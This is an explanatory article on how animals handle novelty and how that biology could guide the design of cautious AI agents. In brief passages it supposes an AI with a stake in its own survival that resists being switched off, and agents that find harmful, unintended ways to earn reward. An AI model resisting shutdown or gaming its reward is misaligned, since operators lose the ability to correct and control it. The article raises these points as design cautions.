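# Novelty-induced caution in animals as a design precedent for cautious artificial agents

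## What novelty-induced caution is and why designers of agents study it

Novelty-induced caution is the pausing, watching and gradual approach that many animals show toward unfamiliar things and places. Biologists have described wariness of the new in insects, fish, reptiles and humans, among others. Artificial agents are programs that choose and carry out actions with some independence. Their designers are interested in this caution because agents also encounter situations their training did not prepare them for, and some of the mistakes they can make there are irreversible.

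Laboratory mice show this caution when they meet a new object. In *Hunger modulates exploration through suppression of dopamine signaling*, Kamath, Lodder and colleagues (2025) let each mouse roam an empty arena, about 60 centimeters on a side, for roughly 25 minutes a day. After two days, they put a single inert toy building block near one corner. The mouse then repeatedly approached the block and backed away, in short bouts. On some visits it kept its tail farther from the block than its nose the whole time, in a posture much like the low forward stretch rodents use to inspect possible dangers. On others it let its tail come closer to the block than its nose, and researchers take this switch as a sign that the animal judges the risk to be lower. In *Striatal dopamine explains novelty-induced behavioral dynamics and individual variability in threat prediction*, Akiti, Tsutsui-Kimura and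 colleagues (2022) found that mice typically investigated a new object first, then either engaged with it or avoided it.

Novelty-induced caution involves five functions, and it helps to distinguish them because an animal or a machine could have some without the others.

The mouse has to *detect* that the block is unfamiliar. Dorfman, Subach and Scharf (2026), in *A neuro‐behavioural model of neophobia*, argue that unfamiliarity is a matter of degree, since no stimulus is entirely new to an animal. The brain places each one at some distance from earlier experiences, good and bad, and a chance resemblance to something harmful makes the animal warier. The mouse then *halts* what it was doing. Most animals freeze when they notice a threat, according to *Cognitive Control of Escape Behaviour*, and the pause lets them update their estimate of the danger and weigh it against what they would lose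 by fleeing. That evidence concerns threats rather than toy blocks, but a pause gives the mouse time for the same update.

Next the mouse makes its stretched approach to *gather information*. It also *chooses a graded response* from the many combinations of distance, duration and posture between ignoring the block and bolting from it. With repeated safe contact, it *relaxes*. Kamath and colleagues saw signs of this in the tail of the striatum, a region deep in the forebrain. The chemical messenger dopamine surged there each time a mouse began to retreat from the block, and the surge shrank over repeated visits.

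Software that flags an unfamiliar input but carries on regardless has only the detection part of novelty-induced caution. An agent that halts but cannot investigate will either stay halted or resume knowing no more than before.

### Seeking the new and avoiding it

Neophobia is avoidance of, or delayed approach to, new objects, foods or places. Neophilia is attraction to new things. *Neophilia in wolves and dogs* treats the two as independent motivations rather than opposite ends of one scale, since an animal that has no fear of a strange object may also have no interest in it. Researchers also measure them differently. *Seizing opportunities*, a study of Goffin's cockatoos, explains that the usual test for neophobia compares how long an animal takes to feed beside a new object with how long it takes without one. Tests for neophilia often leave out the food and record how soon the animal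 approaches the object and how long it handles it.

Both measures are ambiguous. Dorfman and colleagues point out that a delay before entering a new place could reflect either strong fear or a weak urge to explore, and they find that researchers do not agree on how to define neophobia. It may not be a single trait. *Spatial neophobia is still not correlated with object neophobia* reports that wariness of new objects does not predict wariness of new places in wild-caught house sparrows. In *Neural substrates and neuroendocrine mechanisms underlying neophobia in vertebrates*, Henry, Wilson and Lattin stress the need to separate neophobia from both neophilia and anxiety-related behavior. A designer who reads that a species is "neophobic" should therefore ask what the animal did and what it stood to gain by doing otherwise.

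The same animal can both seek and avoid novelty because a new thing may be a resource or a danger, and the animal often cannot tell which from a distance. Getting close enough to find out exposes it to harm if the thing is dangerous. Psychologists call this an approach-avoidance conflict, in which the same thing motivates both approach and withdrawal. Short visits with retreats between them are a reasonable response, since the animal learns something on each visit while limiting its time at risk.

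Kamath and colleagues' experiment with hungry mice is a modest test of the two-motive view. Hungry mice spent longer at the block than well-fed mice and exposed their tails for a larger share of that time, but they did not approach it more often. Hunger seems to have reduced their caution without increasing their attraction. But suppressing the activity of "hunger neurons" in hungry mice also reduced the number of approaches, which complicates this interpretation.

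The mouse's behavior near the block is called risk assessment, which means gathering information about a possible danger. *Nocturnal Risk Assessment and Its Association With Anxiety Symptoms* divides it into attention, in which an animal or person notices the features of the threat, and action, in which they move cautiously to keep exposure low. Unlike avoidance, risk assessment can involve approaching the threat, as the mouse does when it stretches toward the block.

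### Fear and anxiety

Clinical researchers would more often call the mouse's state anxiety, though in ordinary speech the mouse is afraid of the block. The US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) separates the two in its catalog of basic mental functions. Its entry *Acute Threat (“Fear”)* covers defensive behavior against perceived danger, and its entry *Potential Threat (“Anxiety”)* covers the state in which harm is possible but distant, ambiguous or unlikely. NIMH lists enhanced risk assessment under anxiety. *Differentiating anxiety from fear* separates them by behavior, with fear driving an animal to escape or avoid a threat and anxiety accompanying a cautious approach to one. New and ambiguous things are classed with anxiety and engage what one influential theory calls the behavioral inhibition system.

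NIMH describes responses to near and remote threats as qualitatively different. *Adaptation of Threat Responses Within the Negative Valence Framework* puts more emphasis on probability. A rat that might meet a cat and a rat that has just seen one face the same source of danger but different chances of attack. The same work cites rats that lived in an enclosure where foraging sometimes brought a shock. When the probability of shock was low, they ate fewer, larger meals and kept their weight. When it was higher, they ate less and lost weight. The two positions are compatible because a gradual rise in an animal's estimate of danger can cause it to switch from one pattern of behavior to another. For a designer, this means that an agent could compute one continuous quantity and still need several distinct responses to it.

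The name "neophobia", which literally means fear of the new, fits this scheme badly. Dorfman and colleagues use "fear" for any internal state that makes an animal act to reduce the effect of something aversive, a definition broad enough to include a lizard sheltering from the heat. Under the narrower clinical usage, most of what ecologists measure as neophobia would count as anxiety.

### How machines came to seek novelty

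The machine side of the comparison has its own vocabulary, which Mahajan and Seymour (2026), in *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning*, set out alongside the biology. An agent observes a *state*, meaning its current situation, takes an *action*, and receives a number, the *reward*, together with a new state. Its *policy* is the rule that maps states to actions. *Reinforcement learning* is a family of methods by which an agent improves its policy through this feedback. The agent's target is the discounted sum of all future rewards, which the field calls the return:

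$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives less weight to later rewards. The *value* of a state is the expected return from that state onward when the agent follows its policy.

Some agents learn values by trial and error alone. Others also learn a *world model*, which predicts how their surroundings change and respond to their actions, and use it to try out plans in simulation. Both kinds learn from *prediction error*, the difference between what a model predicted and what happened. An agent that expected a reward of 5 and got 2 has an error in value, and the outcome was worse than expected. An agent whose world model predicted an empty road and whose camera shows a mattress has an error about the state of the world. This second error shows only that the model fits the situation poorly, not whether the situation is good or bad,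 so it is a natural measure of unfamiliarity.

Reinforcement learning has mostly treated unfamiliarity as a thing to seek. Jaegle, Mehrpour and Rust (2019), in *Visual novelty, curiosity, and intrinsic reward in machine learning and the brain*, explain why with a monkey that is looking for fruit in a large tree. If fruit is rare, a monkey that picks branches at random will keep returning to bare ones and may never find any, so it has nothing to learn from. A monkey that enjoys new branches for their own sake will cover the tree. Engineers get the same effect by adding a novelty term to the standard equation for value:

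$$V(s) = \max_a \left[ R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s')] + \beta N(s) \right]$$

The first two terms are the immediate reward R for the best action a and the discounted value of the state s′ expected to follow. N(s) is the novelty of the current state, which in the simplest version is higher for states with fewer earlier visits. β sets how much novelty counts relative to ordinary reward.

Researchers have applied the idea to language models. *CDE* (2025) describes a training method that gives a model a bonus for producing sentences to which the model assigns low probability, capped at a fraction of the task reward. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey of such methods, notes that a model can raise a novelty score calculated word by word by writing incoherent text.

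Avoidance of novelty has received much less attention. Shen and Dayan (2025) note this imbalance in *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes*. Much of it probably arose because the field developed around video games, where an agent that dies can restart. Outside games, the harm can be permanent. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, point out that an agent that explores enough to be sure of eventually finding the best policy in any environment must sooner or later try every sequence of actions, including those that destroy it. They add that agents often discover unintended and harmful ways to earn reward, and that these also tend to lie in unfamiliar situations. Their agent gives novelty a negative value and hands control to a trusted mentor when its expected return drops too low. A driving system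 in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) also reverses the usual practice of rewarding novelty. Its designers, like others, call the world model's prediction error "curiosity", but they use a large error to lower the threshold at which a safety intervention takes over, rather than to reward the agent.

A designer who wants caution must do more than make β negative. Mahajan and Seymour describe neophobia in roughly that way, as a pessimistic starting value for whatever the animal has not yet tried, but they also explain that one fixed pessimistic value cannot produce the alternation of approach and retreat that animals show. An agent that only marks down the unknown will keep away from the block and so never learn that it is harmless. Such an agent has detection and a crude form of avoidance, but it lacks the information gathering and the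 relaxation that make a mouse's caution temporary.

### What a designer can borrow

A design precedent is an existing solution to a similar problem, which a designer examines for parts to reuse. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) recommend this selective approach to engineers who look to brains for safer machines. They value the brain's ability to cope with conditions far from past experience and to explore without disaster, but warn that copying it wholesale would also copy human failings. They use the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a brain solves, the procedure it uses and the tissue that carries out the procedure. An engineer can often reuse the procedure without copying the tissue, though they acknowledge that no one can be certain in advance which details make the original work.

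In the case of caution, an evolved mechanism has at least three separable things to offer: a calculation, an architecture and a motive.

A calculation is a rule that turns one quantity into another, such as one that lowers the estimate of danger a little after each harmless visit, and it can run on any hardware. An architecture is an arrangement of parts. Mahajan and Seymour review proposals that give an agent two controllers, one that learns about rewards and another that learns only about punishments, so that a large reward can never erase the memory of a harm. In some versions, the punishment controller gains influence when outcomes are hard to predict and loses it as the agent learns. Researchers have tried a two-controller design on a small wheeled robot in mazes, where early learning about "pain" helped it reach its goals later.

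The motive for a mouse's caution is its own survival. Mahajan and Seymour distinguish safe exploration, which guards against outside dangers while an agent learns, from self-preservation, which responds to damage in the agent itself, such as an injury or a failed component. They regard both as priorities for any machine meant to survive in the physical world. Many designers will want caution without self-preservation. A warehouse robot can slow down near an unfamiliar shape to protect anyone who may be behind it, without having a stake in its own continued operation. A machine that did have such a stake might resist people who tried to switch it off.

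The effect of hunger shows why designers should be able to copy some parts of animal caution without the others. A starving mouse benefits from discounting danger because it will die if it finds no food. An agent built on a faithful copy of the same circuit would grow bolder the more urgently it needed to finish its task, which is often when its operators would most like it to stop and ask.

How far a designer can rely on a biological finding depends on the method behind it. When Kamath and colleagues compared 9 hungry mice with 8 fed ones, they found that an internal need can alter caution, but not how it does so. Their recordings showed that dopamine surges were about as large in hungry mice as in fed ones over the first several visits, then faded faster in the hungry mice, which suggests that hunger speeds up relaxation without changing detection. But a recorded signal may merely accompany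 the behavior, so the team used light to trigger dopamine release in hungry mice whenever they came within 7 centimeters of the block's center, at a strength matched to the effect of a foot shock. Those mice spent less time with the block than hungry controls did, which shows that the signal can cause caution. The team proposes that the signal represents an error in predicted threat, but this remains an interpretation, and Shen and Dayan account for similar behavior with a different calculation.

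Damage to a brain region can show whether an animal needs that region to be cautious. A fitted model can show that a given calculation is enough to reproduce the behavior, though a different calculation may reproduce it equally well. Comparisons between species provide evidence about when caution is beneficial, which circuit tracing cannot provide. Finding out whether any of this works in a machine requires building the agent and testing it in unfamiliar conditions.

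## Drug and lesion studies: the behavioral inhibition system

Anti-anxiety drugs leave a rat as ready as ever to flee from a cat, but they make it less hesitant in a place where a cat might be. By 1970, the British psychologist Jeffrey Gray had noticed that damage to the hippocampus, a brain structure best known for its role in memory, has similar effects. He inferred that the drugs and the damage weaken the same system, and that this system produces anxiety. He called it the behavioral inhibition system (BIS). It stops an animal that has strong reasons both to do something and not to do it, and makes the animal investigate.

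### How Gray inferred the system

Gray built on experiments by the psychologist Neal Miller, which McNaughton (2011) recounts in *Fear, anxiety and their disorders*. Miller gave hungry rats both food and electric shocks at the end of a straight alley. The rats' tendency to avoid the food fell off more steeply with distance than their tendency to approach it, so approach was stronger far from the food and avoidance was stronger close to it. The rats ran partway and dithered where the two tendencies were equal. A barbiturate, a sedative then prescribed for anxiety, shifted the balance without abolishing either tendency, which was early evidence for a third system that acts on the other two.

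Gray gave animals a barbiturate and took any behavior it changed to depend on the anxiety system. The drug weakened *passive avoidance*, in which an animal avoids harm by holding back, for instance by not stepping onto a floor that has shocked it. It did not weaken *active avoidance*, in which the animal must act, for instance by leaving. Deliberate damage to the hippocampus (a lesion) had much the same effect. At that point he had tested one drug on a handful of behaviors.

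Gray and his colleague Neil McNaughton later extended the comparison to many more tasks and to newer drugs. McNaughton's summary lists 16 kinds of task. In all 16, the drugs and the lesions either change behavior in the same direction or both have no effect. The table lists eight of them.

| Task | Effect of hippocampal lesions and of anti-anxiety drugs |
|---|---|
| Pressing a bar for a reward that always comes | None |
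| Escaping from shock | None |
| Responding after rewards have stopped | Continues for longer |
| Shuttling between two compartments to avoid shock | Improves |
| Holding back from a punished action | Worsens |
| Waiting between responses to earn a reward | Worsens |
| Switching to a new location after the rewarded one changes | Worsens |
| Finding a hidden platform in a pool of water | Worsens |

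The shuttling task is especially informative because holding back is a handicap in it. To avoid the next shock, the rat has to run back to a compartment where it was shocked earlier. A treatment that dulled pain or reduced motivation should make the rat worse at this task, but these treatments make it better.

Drugs and lesions both have unintended effects, so Gray and McNaughton (2000), in *The Neuropsychology of Anxiety*, looked for effects shared by different drugs or different lesions. Older anti-anxiety drugs also relax muscles and prevent seizures. Newer ones such as buspirone act on different receptors and do neither, so an effect common to both groups probably relates to anxiety. *Behavioural effects of large septo-hippocampal lesions*, an appendix to the book, applies the same reasoning to lesions. The septum, a region near the hippocampus, relays signals into and out of it. A large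 lesion in either region also cuts nerve fibers that only pass through, so Gray and McNaughton relied on the effects that the two lesions share.

The inference has weak points. Few experiments have tested drugs and lesions side by side, so the comparison rests on summaries of hundreds of separate studies. The memory researcher Howard Eichenbaum and his colleagues objected that such tallies favor the majority result over exceptions that a theory ought to explain. Gray and McNaughton answered that they had sorted the studies by procedure and could account for many of the exceptions, but some remain. After shock, rats with septal damage fight more, while those with hippocampal damage probably fight less. Some of the newer drugs also impair active avoidance, which the theory predicts they should not affect.

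Corr (2013) also points out in *Approach and Avoidance Behaviour* that the early theory risked being circular, because it defined the inputs to the anxiety system partly by whether anti-anxiety drugs altered the response to them. Later anti-anxiety drugs gave the theory a fairer test because they belonged to chemical families that Gray had not used to build it. They too slowed the theta rhythm, a regular electrical pulse in the hippocampus. McNaughton reports that every anti-anxiety drug his laboratory tested slowed this rhythm and that the other types of drug it tested did not.

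### Approach, escape and inhibition

Corr describes the BIS as one of three systems. The behavioral approach system responds to rewards, such as food or a mate, and moves the animal toward them. The fight-flight-freeze system responds to things the animal wants to get away from, such as a predator. The BIS responds when the other two produce incompatible tendencies of about equal strength.

McNaughton also links fear to escape and anxiety to cautious approach. He counts freezing as fear because it evolved to help animals avoid danger. An anxious animal may also go still while it decides whether to go on, but in a different posture. On this account, halting in front of a strange object and freezing at the sight of a predator come from different systems, though they can look alike.

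The most secure conclusion from this line of work is that a drug can change halting without changing fleeing, or the reverse. According to *The behavioural profile of anxiolytic drugs*, another appendix to the 2000 book, anti-anxiety drugs do not affect flight, freezing or active avoidance of a threat, but they do reduce the behavior rats show when a predator might be around. In mice, drugs prescribed for panic shorten the distance at which the animal flees from an approaching predator. However, reduced activity does not always involve the BIS. Corr notes that an animal also does less when a punishment simply outweighs a reward, and anti-anxiety drugs do not alter that.

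### From mismatch to conflict

In Gray's 1982 version of the theory, the hippocampus was a comparator that checked events against what the animal expected. It interrupted behavior when the two did not match or when a signal of punishment or lost reward appeared. The 2000 revision replaced these triggers with a single one, conflict between goals. A goal here is a thing or place together with a tendency to respond to it, such as food at the end of an alley and the urge to run to it.

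One reason for the change was that the drugs and lesions also impaired performance on tasks that involved no threat. For example, a rat that found food in the right arm of a maze yesterday and has to choose the left arm today has two approach tendencies and must suppress one. Another reason concerns uncertainty, which some researchers regard as the essence of anxiety. McNaughton points out that Miller's rats dithered even though they were certain that both the food and the shock were there.

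In the revised mechanism, the hippocampus continuously adds up signals from the areas that represent goals. When two goals become active at high and similar strength, the total passes a threshold and the hippocampus produces an output. This requires no information about what the goals are, only that more than one is strongly active. The output stops the current action and raises arousal and attention. Gray and McNaughton suggest that one pathway, through the nucleus accumbens, may both interrupt movement and boost sensory processing.

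The output also returns to the areas whose activity caused the conflict, where it increases the weight of bad outcomes. This repeats on every cycle until one goal is dominant enough to control movement. If the conflict persists, further output starts risk assessment, so that the animal can resolve it with new information. The extra negative weight also attaches to the memories the animal is forming, which makes it warier next time. Gray and McNaughton propose that the same process can run internally, without the animal investigating the outside world, and that in people this amounts to rumination.

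### A worked example

Suppose a hungry rat comes to the mouth of an unfamiliar tunnel that smells of food. Let A be the strength of its tendency to approach and N the strength of its tendency to avoid, with w the weight on bad outcomes. The numbers here are only illustrative. The balance is

$$D = A - wN$$

and A = 10, N = 9 and w = 1 at the start. Assume that the system halts the rat whenever both tendencies are strong and neither leads by at least 3, and that each cycle adds 0.2 to w.

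| Cycle | w | wN | D | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0 | 9.0 | +1.0 | Halts |
| 1 | 1.2 | 10.8 | −0.8 | Stays at the entrance, alert |
| 2 | 1.4 | 12.6 | −2.6 | Stretches forward and sniffs |
| 3 | 1.6 | 14.4 | −4.4 | Backs away |

The rat backs away only if it learns nothing in the meantime. If it sniffs in cycle 2 and finds no trace of a predator, N might fall to 4. The balance would then be 10 − 1.4 × 4 = +4.4, and the rat would go in. The raised weight therefore makes withdrawal the default, but new evidence can still reverse it.

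Damage to the hippocampus removes both the required margin of 3 and the increase in the weight. Approach outweighs avoidance by 10 to 9, so the rat enters at once. If a cat is sitting in the tunnel, N might be 30. Avoidance then outweighs approach by 20, so there is no conflict to resolve, and the rat flees whether or not its hippocampus is intact. The same arithmetic explains why the drugs change hesitation but not flight.

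### Silencing single pathways in rats

The classic lesions permanently destroyed a whole structure, but researchers can now silence a single connection for about an hour. They use a virus to put an artificial receptor into chosen neurons, then infuse a drug where those neurons' fibers end to activate the receptor. Most of this work targets the ventral hippocampus, the lower part of the hippocampus in rats, which corresponds to the front part in people.

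Yeates, Leavitt and colleagues (2022), in *Parallel ventral hippocampus-lateral septum pathways differentially regulate approach-avoidance conflict*, silenced two routes from the ventral hippocampus to the septum, one from the subfield CA3 and the other from the subfield CA1. They first taught rats that one set of cues in a maze meant sugar, another a mild shock and a third nothing. Then they offered a choice between an arm with the neutral cues and a conflict arm with both the sugar and shock cues. Ten control rats divided their time about equally between the two arms. The 11 rats with a silenced CA3 route spent far longer in the conflict arm and retreated from it less often, as the theory predicts. When the sugar or shock cues appeared alone, these rats behaved like controls.

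The same researchers also put hungry rats in an unfamiliar room with a single food pellet, a situation close to that of the rat at the tunnel. Rats with a silenced CA3 route bit the pellet sooner than controls did, but they were no faster in their home cages. Like the controls, they also spent extra time in a newly opened arm of a maze. Silencing this route therefore reduced caution about a new place but left the detection of novelty intact.

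Other results are harder to fit to the theory. Silencing either route had no effect on behavior in the elevated plus maze, a standard test of anxiety in rodents that uses a raised cross with two walled arms and two exposed ones. Silencing the CA1 route made rats spend more time in both arms of the cue maze but made them slower to bite the pellet in the new room. Slow feeding is usually taken as a sign of anxiety. Yeates and colleagues think these rats were instead too busy exploring, which is plausible given their behavior in the maze, but the feeding test alone cannot distinguish anxiety from exploration.

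A different pathway from CA1 has the opposite effect on conflict. In *Ventral hippocampus to nucleus accumbens shell circuit regulates approach decisions* (2025), Patterson, Khan and colleagues silenced the connection from CA1 to the outer part of the nucleus accumbens in 17 rats and compared them with 17 controls that had the same receptor but received saline. The silenced rats looked back and forth between the arms more before choosing, retreated more often and tended to avoid the conflict arm, though the last difference was only borderline significant. Again, the effect disappeared when the sugar or shock cues appeared alone. In an intact rat, this connection seems to help end hesitation in favor of approach.

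Which brain region handles conflict may even depend on what the animal has encountered. Dhawan, Pinter and colleagues (2023), in *Male rodent perirhinal cortex, but not ventral hippocampus, inhibition induces approach bias*, used pairs of objects as signals instead of patterns on a maze's walls and floor. After seeing one object that meant sugar and one that meant shock, rats stayed longer near the sugar dispenser if the researchers had silenced the perirhinal cortex, a region near the hippocampus that helps animals recognize objects. Silencing the ventral hippocampus did not have this effect. The perirhinal effect was weaker but still present when a neutral object replaced one of the pair, so it did not require strong conflict. The objects were familiar by then, so the experiment does not settle which region makes a mouse hesitate in front of a new toy block, but it suggests that results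 from new rooms may not apply to new objects.

### Approach and avoidance in people

Bach, Guitart-Masip and colleagues (2014), in *Human Hippocampus Arbitrates Approach-Avoidance Conflict*, used a computer game to test the rat's conflict between approach and avoidance in people. Players collected tokens worth money while a virtual predator slept in one corner of a grid. If it woke and caught them, they lost everything collected in that round. The frame color showed which of three predators was present, with a 20, 50 or 80 percent chance of catching the player. In 19 people who played in a brain scanner, activity in the front of the left hippocampus rose with the level of threat, even after the researchers controlled for the player's position and speed.

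Seven epilepsy patients with scarring of the hippocampus also played, along with 12 healthy participants. The patients spent less time in the safe corner. When the predator woke, it caught them 96 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the healthy participants. Both groups gave similar estimates of the danger overall, so the patients had not simply failed to learn which predators were dangerous. Their medication might have reduced their anxiety, though, and Bach and colleagues could not rule out subtle damage to the neighboring amygdala.

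The theory predicts that brain activity should peak when approach and avoidance are balanced, not when threat is highest. The scanner results are a weak test of this, since a simple threat monitor would also produce a steady rise with threat. Better evidence comes from an earlier experiment that Shadli, Russell and colleagues (2025) describe in *Frontal localisation of a theory-based anxiety disorder biomarker*. The experimenters held a possible gain of money constant and varied the possible loss. A slow rhythm over the right front of the scalp was strongest when gain and loss balanced, and weaker when either was clearly larger. Shadli and colleagues also use a task in which people must cancel a button press at short notice. A similar rhythm increases when stopping and going are about equally likely, and three chemical families of anti-anxiety drug reduce it. Scalp electrodes cannot record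 directly from the hippocampus, so its role in this rhythm is inferred from experiments in rats.

### Is it memory?

One objection is that the hippocampus serves memory and navigation, so an animal with a damaged hippocampus might enter a dangerous place because it has forgotten the danger or does not recognize the place.

Gray and McNaughton reply that the memory problems are themselves failures to resolve conflict. On their view, the hippocampus also attaches negative weight to incorrect memories, weakening them rather than strengthening the correct memories they compete with. They point out that patients with hippocampal damage often give answers that would have been right in slightly different circumstances, as one would expect if the patients could not suppress a rival memory. The case for the BIS does not require this bold claim about memory. It is enough to show that damage alters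 decisions under conflict even when the relevant memories are intact.

Le Duc, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *Hippocampal damage disrupts the latent decision-making processes underlying approach-avoidance conflict processing*, tested this in 8 people with hippocampal damage and 25 healthy people. The participants learned that approaching some images won points and approaching others lost them, and both groups had learned this equally well by the end of training. They then saw the images in pairs. The groups did not differ in how often they approached pairs of winning images or avoided pairs of losing ones. But when a pair combined a winning image with a losing one, the patients approached it about 19 percentage points more often than the healthy participants did.

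Le Duc and colleagues also fitted a model in which a person accumulates evidence until it reaches a threshold for one choice or the other. On conflicting pairs, healthy people's evidence moved quickly toward avoidance. The patients' evidence hardly moved in either direction, and they needed less of it to decide. That pattern resembles the worked example with the weight on bad outcomes stuck at 1. But the patients also started out leaning toward approach on every kind of trial, which a system that acts only during conflict would not explain. They did as well as the healthy group on two tests of competing responses, one of which was naming the ink color of a word that spells a different color. This fits Gray and McNaughton's view that the hippocampus deals with conflicts between goals rather than between movements.

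In *Parsing the Role of the Hippocampus in Approach–Avoidance Conflict*, Loh, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) found signals in the front of the hippocampus during a gambling task designed to control for spatial processing, which suggests that the signals did not reflect navigation. Animal research also links navigation and memory formation mainly to the dorsal hippocampus, the opposite end from the one that matters most for caution.

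### What the hippocampus computes

That division answers the memory objection but raises another. If the parts of the hippocampus do different jobs, they may not form a single system with a single output. The routes to the septum and the nucleus accumbens have opposite effects, which are hard to reconcile with a general signal that always adds weight to bad outcomes. Yeates and colleagues keep the idea that the ventral hippocampus responds to conflict but propose that it controls behavior through several separate channels. In the 2000 theory, the final effect already depended on the regions that receive the signal, but the theory still predicted a shift toward avoidance. Patterson and colleagues found a pathway that shifts behavior away from avoidance.

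Lesion and drug studies also do not show what the brain is calculating. *Disentangling Hippocampal and Amygdala Contribution to Human Anxiety-Like Behavior* lists three possibilities for the ventral hippocampus: it may inhibit behavior when it detects conflict, represent the threat, or suppress the representation of the reward. All three predict that a rat without a ventral hippocampus will enter the tunnel sooner. In the second cycle of the worked example, raising the weight on bad outcomes gave 10 − 1.4 × 9 = −2.6. Cutting the value of the food to 64 percent gives 0.64 × 10 − 9, which is also −2.6, so observing whether the rat goes in cannot distinguish the two. Yeates and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their data, which cannot show whether their rats wanted the sugar more or minded the shock less.

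### An interrupt for conflicting goals

Engineers can still use the architecture without knowing which calculation is correct. One process pursues rewards, another avoids harm, and a third compares the strength of the two and stops the agent when both are strong and nearly equal. The two-controller agents that Mahajan and Seymour review already have the first two processes. The third can be small because it needs only the strengths of the competing goals, not their content. Engineers could test this third process as Yeates and colleagues tested rats, by switching it off and checking that only the agent's behavior under conflict changes.

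Such an interrupt responds to conflict between goals rather than to novelty. Suppose a software agent that has to free up disk space finds a large folder of backups. Deleting the folder would serve one of its goals and damage another, so a conflict monitor would stop the agent. A novelty alarm would not, because the agent has seen thousands of such folders. The novelty alarm would also go off needlessly at an unfamiliar file that has no bearing on the agent's goals.

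The conflict monitor cannot react to an unfamiliar danger unless something in the agent treats unfamiliarity as a possible harm. Gray and McNaughton allow for this by counting certain kinds of novelty as potential threats, which is why N is high at the mouth of the tunnel in the worked example. A designer would have to build this link between novelty and threat into an agent deliberately.

A more serious limit is that the rat pauses only when the goals are nearly equal. If the rat were starving and A rose from 10 to 30, approach would win by 21 and the rat would not pause. A designer could fix this by also triggering the interrupt whenever the possible harm passes a fixed level, however large the reward. That would depart from Gray and McNaughton's theory, in which a large enough reward leaves no conflict to detect.

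## Brain recordings: hippocampal signals that something does not match

An animal can treat an unfamiliar thing as a possible harm only if its brain registers that the thing is unfamiliar. The comparator hypothesis is a long-standing account of how the hippocampus does this. In its best-known form, the subfield CA3 supplies a prediction from memory, and the entorhinal cortex, the main route from the senses into the hippocampus, supplies the current input. The subfield CA1 receives both and responds to the difference with a mismatch signal. Gray's 1982 theory of anxiety also relied on a comparator, but he placed it in the subiculum, an output region next to CA1.

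### From rabbits hearing tones to predictions in CA1

According to Numan (2015), in *A Prefrontal-Hippocampal Comparator for Goal-Directed Behavior*, the Russian neurophysiologist Olga Vinogradova was the first to set out the idea in full. She recorded from single CA3 cells in rabbits. When a tone came on, about 60 percent of the cells fired less and about 40 percent fired more. As the tone was repeated, the cells returned to their usual rate, but a slight change in its pitch or length made them respond again. A small change in pitch would not make a cell recover if it was only tired. Vinogradova concluded that the hippocampus was comparing each tone with a stored trace of the earlier ones.

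*Hippocampus as comparator* (2001), her last paper on the subject, describes a very simple comparison between two inputs to CA3. The input from the brainstem signals little more than that something has happened. The input from the cortex arrives later and grows stronger each time the stimulus recurs. If the brainstem signal arrives without a cortical one, the stimulus counts as novel. Most CA3 cells then fall silent, and because their ordinary firing indirectly suppresses the brain's arousal system, arousal rises. Once the cortical input is strong enough, CA3 cells stop responding to the stimulus. This scheme does not involve predicting what will happen next.

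In *The Hippocampal-VTA Loop*, Lisman and Grace (2005) propose that a familiar cue makes CA3 and the neighboring dentate gyrus replay a stored sequence, which predicts the places or events that usually follow. CA3 sends this prediction to CA1, which also receives information directly from the cortex. They are unsure whether CA1 detects a mismatch between the two itself or only passes on a signal computed at an earlier stage. Electrical recordings show that the hippocampus responds differently to unexpected and expected stimuli in less than a tenth of a second.

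### A moved platform and a reshuffled sequence

Fyhn and colleagues, whose experiment Numan describes, trained rats to find an escape platform in a ring-shaped pool while recording from cells in CA1. Once the rats had learned where the platform was, the cells were fairly quiet. The researchers then moved it, and the cells fired faster when the rats found it in its new position. But when the researchers moved the platform on every trial, finding it somewhere new did not raise the firing rate. The extra firing therefore appeared only when the new location contradicted something the rats had learned.

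Dharshan Kumaran and Eleanor Maguire found a similar pattern in people, in a study that Gross (2006) summarizes in *How the Human Brain Detects Unexpected Events*. Volunteers in a brain scanner saw four objects one after another, then saw the same four again, either in the same order, with the last two swapped, or in an entirely new order. The researchers used nearly 1,000 images, so each person saw any given object only twice. When the last two objects were swapped, hippocampal activity looked the same as for an exact repeat until the third object appeared, then rose sharply. An entirely new order produced no more hippocampal activity than a repeat. The entorhinal cortex, by contrast, seemed to respond to new orders in general.

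Kumaran and Maguire propose that the first two objects call up the memory of the whole sequence, which the third object then contradicts. Their explanation assumes that the brain makes no firm prediction until a sequence has begun in the familiar way. Otherwise, a wrong first object should also have produced a mismatch signal.

### Never met before, or not as predicted

"New" can mean that an animal has never met a thing before, or that it made a prediction from what it knew and the prediction failed. A world model needs different mechanisms for the two cases.

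Suppose a swimming robot is looking for a platform that can be in any of four positions. One simple measure of mismatch compares the probability that its world model gave to the likeliest position with the probability that it gave to the position where the platform turned up:

$$M = \log_2 \frac{p_{\text{likeliest}}}{p_{\text{found}}}$$

The table applies this measure to three situations, with made-up probabilities.

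| Situation | Likeliest position | Position found | M | Earlier visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform always in one place, now moved | 0.97 | 0.01 | 6.6 | Many |
| Platform moves on every trial | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | Many |
| Pool the robot has never entered | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | None |

The first two rows reproduce the pattern in Fyhn's rats. In the third, the mismatch detector misses the strange pool, where the robot has the most reason to be careful. M is zero there because the model has no expectations to violate. (A badly calibrated model might make a confident forecast anyway, and then M would depend on whether that forecast happened to be right.) A count of earlier visits identifies the strange pool without a forecast, but it can't detect that somebody has moved the platform in a pool the robot knows well. To detect that, the world model has to make a specific forecast, with a probability,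 before the robot observes the outcome.

Animals do respond to places that are entirely new. Lisman and Grace cite an experiment in which moving a rat to a new cage released dopamine in its hippocampus. Either the hippocampus also detects unfamiliarity itself, as the last version of Vinogradova's theory would allow, or the rat compares each new cage with what it expects of cages in general.

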